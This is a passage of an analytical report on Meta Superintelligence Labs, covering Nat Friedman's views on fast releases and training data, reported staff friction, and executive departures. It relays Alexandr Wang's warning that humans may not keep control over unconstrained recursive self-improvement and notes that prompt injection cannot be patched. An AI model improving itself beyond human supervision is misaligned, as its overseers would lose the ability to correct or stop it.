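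Meta's scramble in August fits his description closely. At least one of the flaws in Muse's virtual machines was related to a 16-year-old Linux bug that came to light in July. Meta had the money and staff to deal with it quickly. Many organisations don't, and plenty of old devices will never be repaired, so the bad period could last a long time for them. Friedman's case for the defenders is also weakest for the kind of product he makes, because it is about bugs in code, which a company can find and fix. Prompt injection comes from the way language models read text, and nobody can remove it with a patch.

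His other main claim was that a model becomes good at a subject when it has very good data on it. When John Collison complained that AI was still poor at finance, Friedman replied that "the models are what they eat". Models are strong in mathematics and software partly because training material for them is easy to make and partly because the people who build AI already understand those subjects. Other fields need someone to collect the data and build practice tasks on which a model can learn by trial and error. He predicted that people would have done this for more fields by the next conference, in May 2027.

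This is in some tension with his forecast of rapid self-improvement, because progress will depend on human labour for a long time if experts have to prepare each new subject by hand. Friedman saw the issue and asked whether models could help construct the data that leads to better models. He didn't answer, saying only that each field should get easier as models master the ones around it. How abruptly the slow period of hand preparation ends depends largely on whether they can help in this way.

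### Wang's warning

Wang wrote about the same prospect much more darkly on X on 22 November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the company's Claude model. Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang thought the remaining obstacles were know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, which is close to what Friedman had said about data. But Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps building better AI without limits.

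Wang did not treat this outcome as settled. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him attacking the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who regard superintelligence as inevitable. After politicians and commentators reacted with alarm, he defended Meta's record, saying that the company was investing more in safety every day and that Zuckerberg had called on all labs, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving people rather than for self-improvement.

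That commitment is compatible with Friedman's description of the labs, because a company can use most of its computing power to serve customers and still make automating research its most important project. Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, so even a small share would pay for a lot of research. Wang's promise limits how much computing power goes into self-improvement, but it doesn't cover who would supervise the work or when they would stop it.

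In April Friedman described what the labs were trying to build, but he did not say whether people could stay in control if the labs succeeded. In November Wang warned about a version of it with no constraints. Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella reports a reaction from Friedman to that warning.

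## What do reports of tension and departures show?

In the Stripe conversation, Patrick Collison also asked Friedman how he had run GitHub. Friedman said that if he could judge a product team by only one number, it would be the time it took to turn an idea into something people could use, watch what they did with it and come up with a better idea. For a new and uncertain product, he liked that to take one day. At GitHub he had found that the staff had "stage fright" and were so worried about spoiling a much-loved site that they were nervous about releasing anything. He pushed them to release a lot and get better with practice. He said he was doing the same at Meta and called it "a huge culture change".

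Friedman thinks large organisations slow down even when nobody wants them to, because people have good reasons in their own jobs not to disturb what already works. He therefore thinks the push for speed has to come from the top. He ignores the organisation chart and deals directly with whoever is doing the work. He conceded that this is "extremely confusing and probably toxic in some ways", but he thought it was the only way. He didn't say whom it harms, but it is probably the managers he bypasses, who still answer for work he has redirected, and engineers who get conflicting instructions from him and their manager.

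Friedman blamed much of the slowness on team size, because the effort of coordinating people grows with roughly the square of their number. Ten people make 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred people make 4,950. Companies cope by dividing the work among small teams, and the software then splits along the same lines. An engineer may have to schedule ten meetings and write ten documents before making a change that affects several pieces. Friedman considered this an affront to good engineers' dignity.

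His example from Meta was a tool for collecting labels, the human judgements about data that AI models learn from. The tool was cumbersome and required many approvals, so starting a new labelling task took a lot of effort. Staff responded by putting many different questions into one big task and running it less often, so they learned less. If labellers misunderstand a question, a team that runs small tasks can find out quickly and reword it, but a team that runs one big task finds out after it has paid for everything. Friedman said that Meta had changed its tools in the first few months, and that anyone can start a task when a tool is easy to use and needs no permission.

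The example convincingly shows how a bad tool changes people's habits. However, approvals at a company like Meta can also control spending or protect users' data, and Friedman didn't say what these were for. He also gave no figures for how much faster his teams had become.

### The first departures

People began leaving MSL within weeks of its founding. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) relayed a WIRED report that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Another researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, said on X that he was leaving to take "a different kind of risk". Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years, was also going to OpenAI.

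Meta's spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed to The Verge that Knight had left TBD Lab, which was Wang's group. He said that Verma and Agarwal had belonged to the wider division, a distinction that The Decoder called "PR hair-splitting". Even if Verma and Agarwal worked under Friedman, their exits are poor evidence about his management, because his group was only about a week old when the news came out.

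The Financial Times reported a more serious dispute at the top. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that Shengjia Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork, and that Meta then gave him the title of chief scientist. Another Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that Zhao had co-founded MSL and had been one of its leaders from the start, which is compatible with the sources' account. The paper also described tension between Zuckerberg and Wang over how fast to go, which Meta dismissed as "manufactured tension without basis in fact".

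On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in MSL, a division of roughly 3,000 people. That total doesn't show how many of the 600 worked for Friedman. It is also weak evidence about morale before the cuts, since the company chose who would go.

Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist at FAIR, left in November to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a plan the Financial Times had reported earlier that month. He reportedly objected to working under Wang and to the change in Meta's research priorities. The dispute was about FAIR and its place in the division, and had no evident connection to consumer products.

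Two executives on the business side, chief revenue officer John Hegeman and business AI head Clara Shih, left at about the same time. Reuters reported both exits in a story that LexisNexis reposted as *Meta’s chief revenue officer John Hegeman leaves to launch startup*. Bloomberg reported that Shih stepped down after her father's unexpected death. Hegeman announced that Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, would take over business AI, which suggests that Shih's unit was outside Friedman's group.

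### Did Meta rush Vibes?

In December 2025, two newspapers published accounts of friction around MSL. *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025), in The New York Times, described TBD Lab's separate space behind glass panels, next to Zuckerberg's office. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Zuckerberg wanted to keep the new team away from the company's bureaucracy.

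The main dispute in Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) was over what Wang's team should build first. Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth reportedly wanted the team to train its new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with rival models before thinking about products. The article also claimed that Bosworth had recently had to cut $2 billion from Reality Labs' proposed budget to pay for Wang's team, but Meta disputes this.

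Friedman was not part of that argument, but his group depended on both sides. It needed Wang's models, and its AI features had to go into apps and headsets that other executives oversaw. If those executives and TBD Lab were working toward different goals, Friedman's job would have been harder however well he managed his own staff.

The Financial Times reported tensions between Friedman and Zuckerberg, according to NDTV's *Suffocating Management*. It said Friedman was under growing pressure to deliver results quickly, which frustrated his team, and that some employees felt Meta was launching products too early to beat its rivals. Insiders said the company had rushed out Vibes to stay ahead of OpenAI's Sora. The same report said Wang had complained privately that Zuckerberg's close control was "suffocating". Storyboard18's *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang flags concerns over Mark Zuckerberg’s 'micromanagement'*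 (2025) attributed that claim to multiple people familiar with the matter. NDTV printed no reply from Meta or Friedman.

The dates fit the claim about Vibes. Meta released it about five weeks after Wang set up Friedman's group and five days before Sora came out. The early version also relied partly on other companies' image and video models, and Meta might have waited for its own if it had been in less of a hurry. None of this proves why Meta chose the date.

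Employees who talk to a reporter can describe their own frustration well, but they are less reliable on how many colleagues share it, and "some employees" could mean three people or fifty. Unhappy staff also have more reason than contented staff to call a newspaper. Still, anonymous sources have been right about MSL when it was possible to check. Meta confirmed Knight's exit, and LeCun left as the Financial Times had said he would. Claims about moods and motives don't get checked in this way.

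Meta therefore probably rushed Vibes, and some of Friedman's staff probably resented it. A rift between Friedman and Zuckerberg is much less certain. A chief executive who has spent billions on a new division will press its head of products for results, which can be unpleasant without being a quarrel. Friedman also kept his job, and in February 2026 he was writing memos for Meta's board that helped shape Muse.

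Some of the pressure may have come from Friedman. A manager who wants to go from idea to feedback in a day will happily release something unfinished, which may be hard on employees who care about polish. But Friedman argues for speed because a team learns from its users, and Meta would have learned very little by beating Sora by five days that it couldn't have learned a week later, so choosing a release date to get ahead of a competitor brings the stress of his method without much of the benefit.

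Meta prepared Muse more patiently, but an anonymous employee still complained to Koebler that the company had put the launch schedule ahead of security. The two complaints about hasty releases came a year apart and concerned different products, so they deserve more attention together than either would alone. They point to Meta's habits at least as much as Friedman's, since neither account establishes who set the release dates.

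### Departures in 2026

The News International's *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026) is about Emily Dalton Smith, though the headline could be mistaken for a reference to Friedman because their job titles were similar. She ran product for "AI for Work", Meta's effort to reorganise its own operations around AI agents. Reuters had seen an internal memo about her exit, which is firmer evidence than a tip.

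Dalton Smith joined Meta in 2015 and had held the new post for about two months. According to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*, her unit owned Metamate, an assistant for Meta's employees, and she was to stay and work with Bosworth until the handover was complete. Meta gave no reason for the change. She worked on internal tools, and her departure did not take anyone from Friedman's consumer group.

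The most bitter revolt that year was in Applied AI, a unit of about 6,500 people that Meta created in March 2026. Applied AI is Maher Saba's organisation, not Friedman's, although Friedman's talk about labelling tools and the words "applied research" in his group's name could suggest a connection. Meta had drafted engineers into the unit to label data, and one told WIRED, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden." The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'* recounts that an employee took over a company livestream to insult a senior executive, and WIRED heard a recording.

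Andrew Tulloch, a prominent researcher, left TBD Lab the day after Muse launched. Citing one person briefed on the matter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until the launch. His reasons were unclear. Meta had not yet answered Gizmodo's request for comment when *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* was published. Much of the interest in Tulloch came from a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg had once offered him as much as $1.5 billion over six years, which Stone called "inaccurate and ridiculous".

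Little evidence links Tulloch's departure to trouble behind the launch, despite the timing. If he waited for the release, he had decided to leave before anyone knew how the public would receive Muse. He also worked on models under Wang.

Rohit Patel, a director at MSL, left Meta in October after eight years to found a small AI company called Ndoc, according to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*. His title doesn't place him in any of the division's four groups. So none of the prominent departures clearly came from Friedman's group, although departures of ordinary product managers and engineers can go unreported.

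MSL was also still attracting people. Luke Metz, a well-known researcher, joined in August 2026, according to a source familiar with the matter cited in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines earlier that year. When researchers change laboratories this often, one exit is weak evidence of a problem at the laboratory they leave.

### Zuckerberg and Wang's account

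In October 2026 Zuckerberg and Wang described the upheaval as planned. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called Wang for advice in April 2025, after the disappointing release of Llama 4, and that Wang sent him a long memo two days later. Its first principle was that a laboratory doesn't need many people and that "talent density is the thing that matters". Its second was to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was ready to rebuild the team, and the Cheeky Pint show notes call the result a "complete talent reboot".

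This explains some of the turnover well. If the plan was a small team of newly recruited stars, Meta would expect to lose some of its older staff. It doesn't explain why Verma and Knight, whom Meta had just recruited, left within a month. The principle is also open to question. Fortune (2025) cited a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that beyond a certain point, adding more high performers made results slightly worse. AI research is a different business, but people who are used to leading can hinder each other there too.

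Both men had reason to tell the story favourably, since they were promoting a new model, Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg had been less upbeat with his own staff after Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May and moved some 7,000 people into AI teams. He told them that the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder. He was talking about Meta as a whole, not Friedman's group in particular.

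Wang's description of his own job leaves Friedman considerable freedom. *Alexandr Wang谈创业管理* (杨, 2026) reports that Wang said he was neither an AI researcher nor a product designer, so he concentrated on hiring people who excelled at both and letting them shape the work. He also described Friedman as a close collaborator. If the Financial Times was right, Wang felt Zuckerberg gave him less freedom than Wang's account gives Friedman.

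More than 200 researchers report directly to Wang, according to Huxiu. Meeting each of them for ten minutes a week would take over 33 hours, so he can't supervise most of them in the usual sense. Friedman works with whomever he needs, regardless of the organization chart. Formal reporting lines are therefore only a rough guide to who directs whose work at MSL, but outsiders trying to attribute a departure or grievance to one leader have little other evidence.
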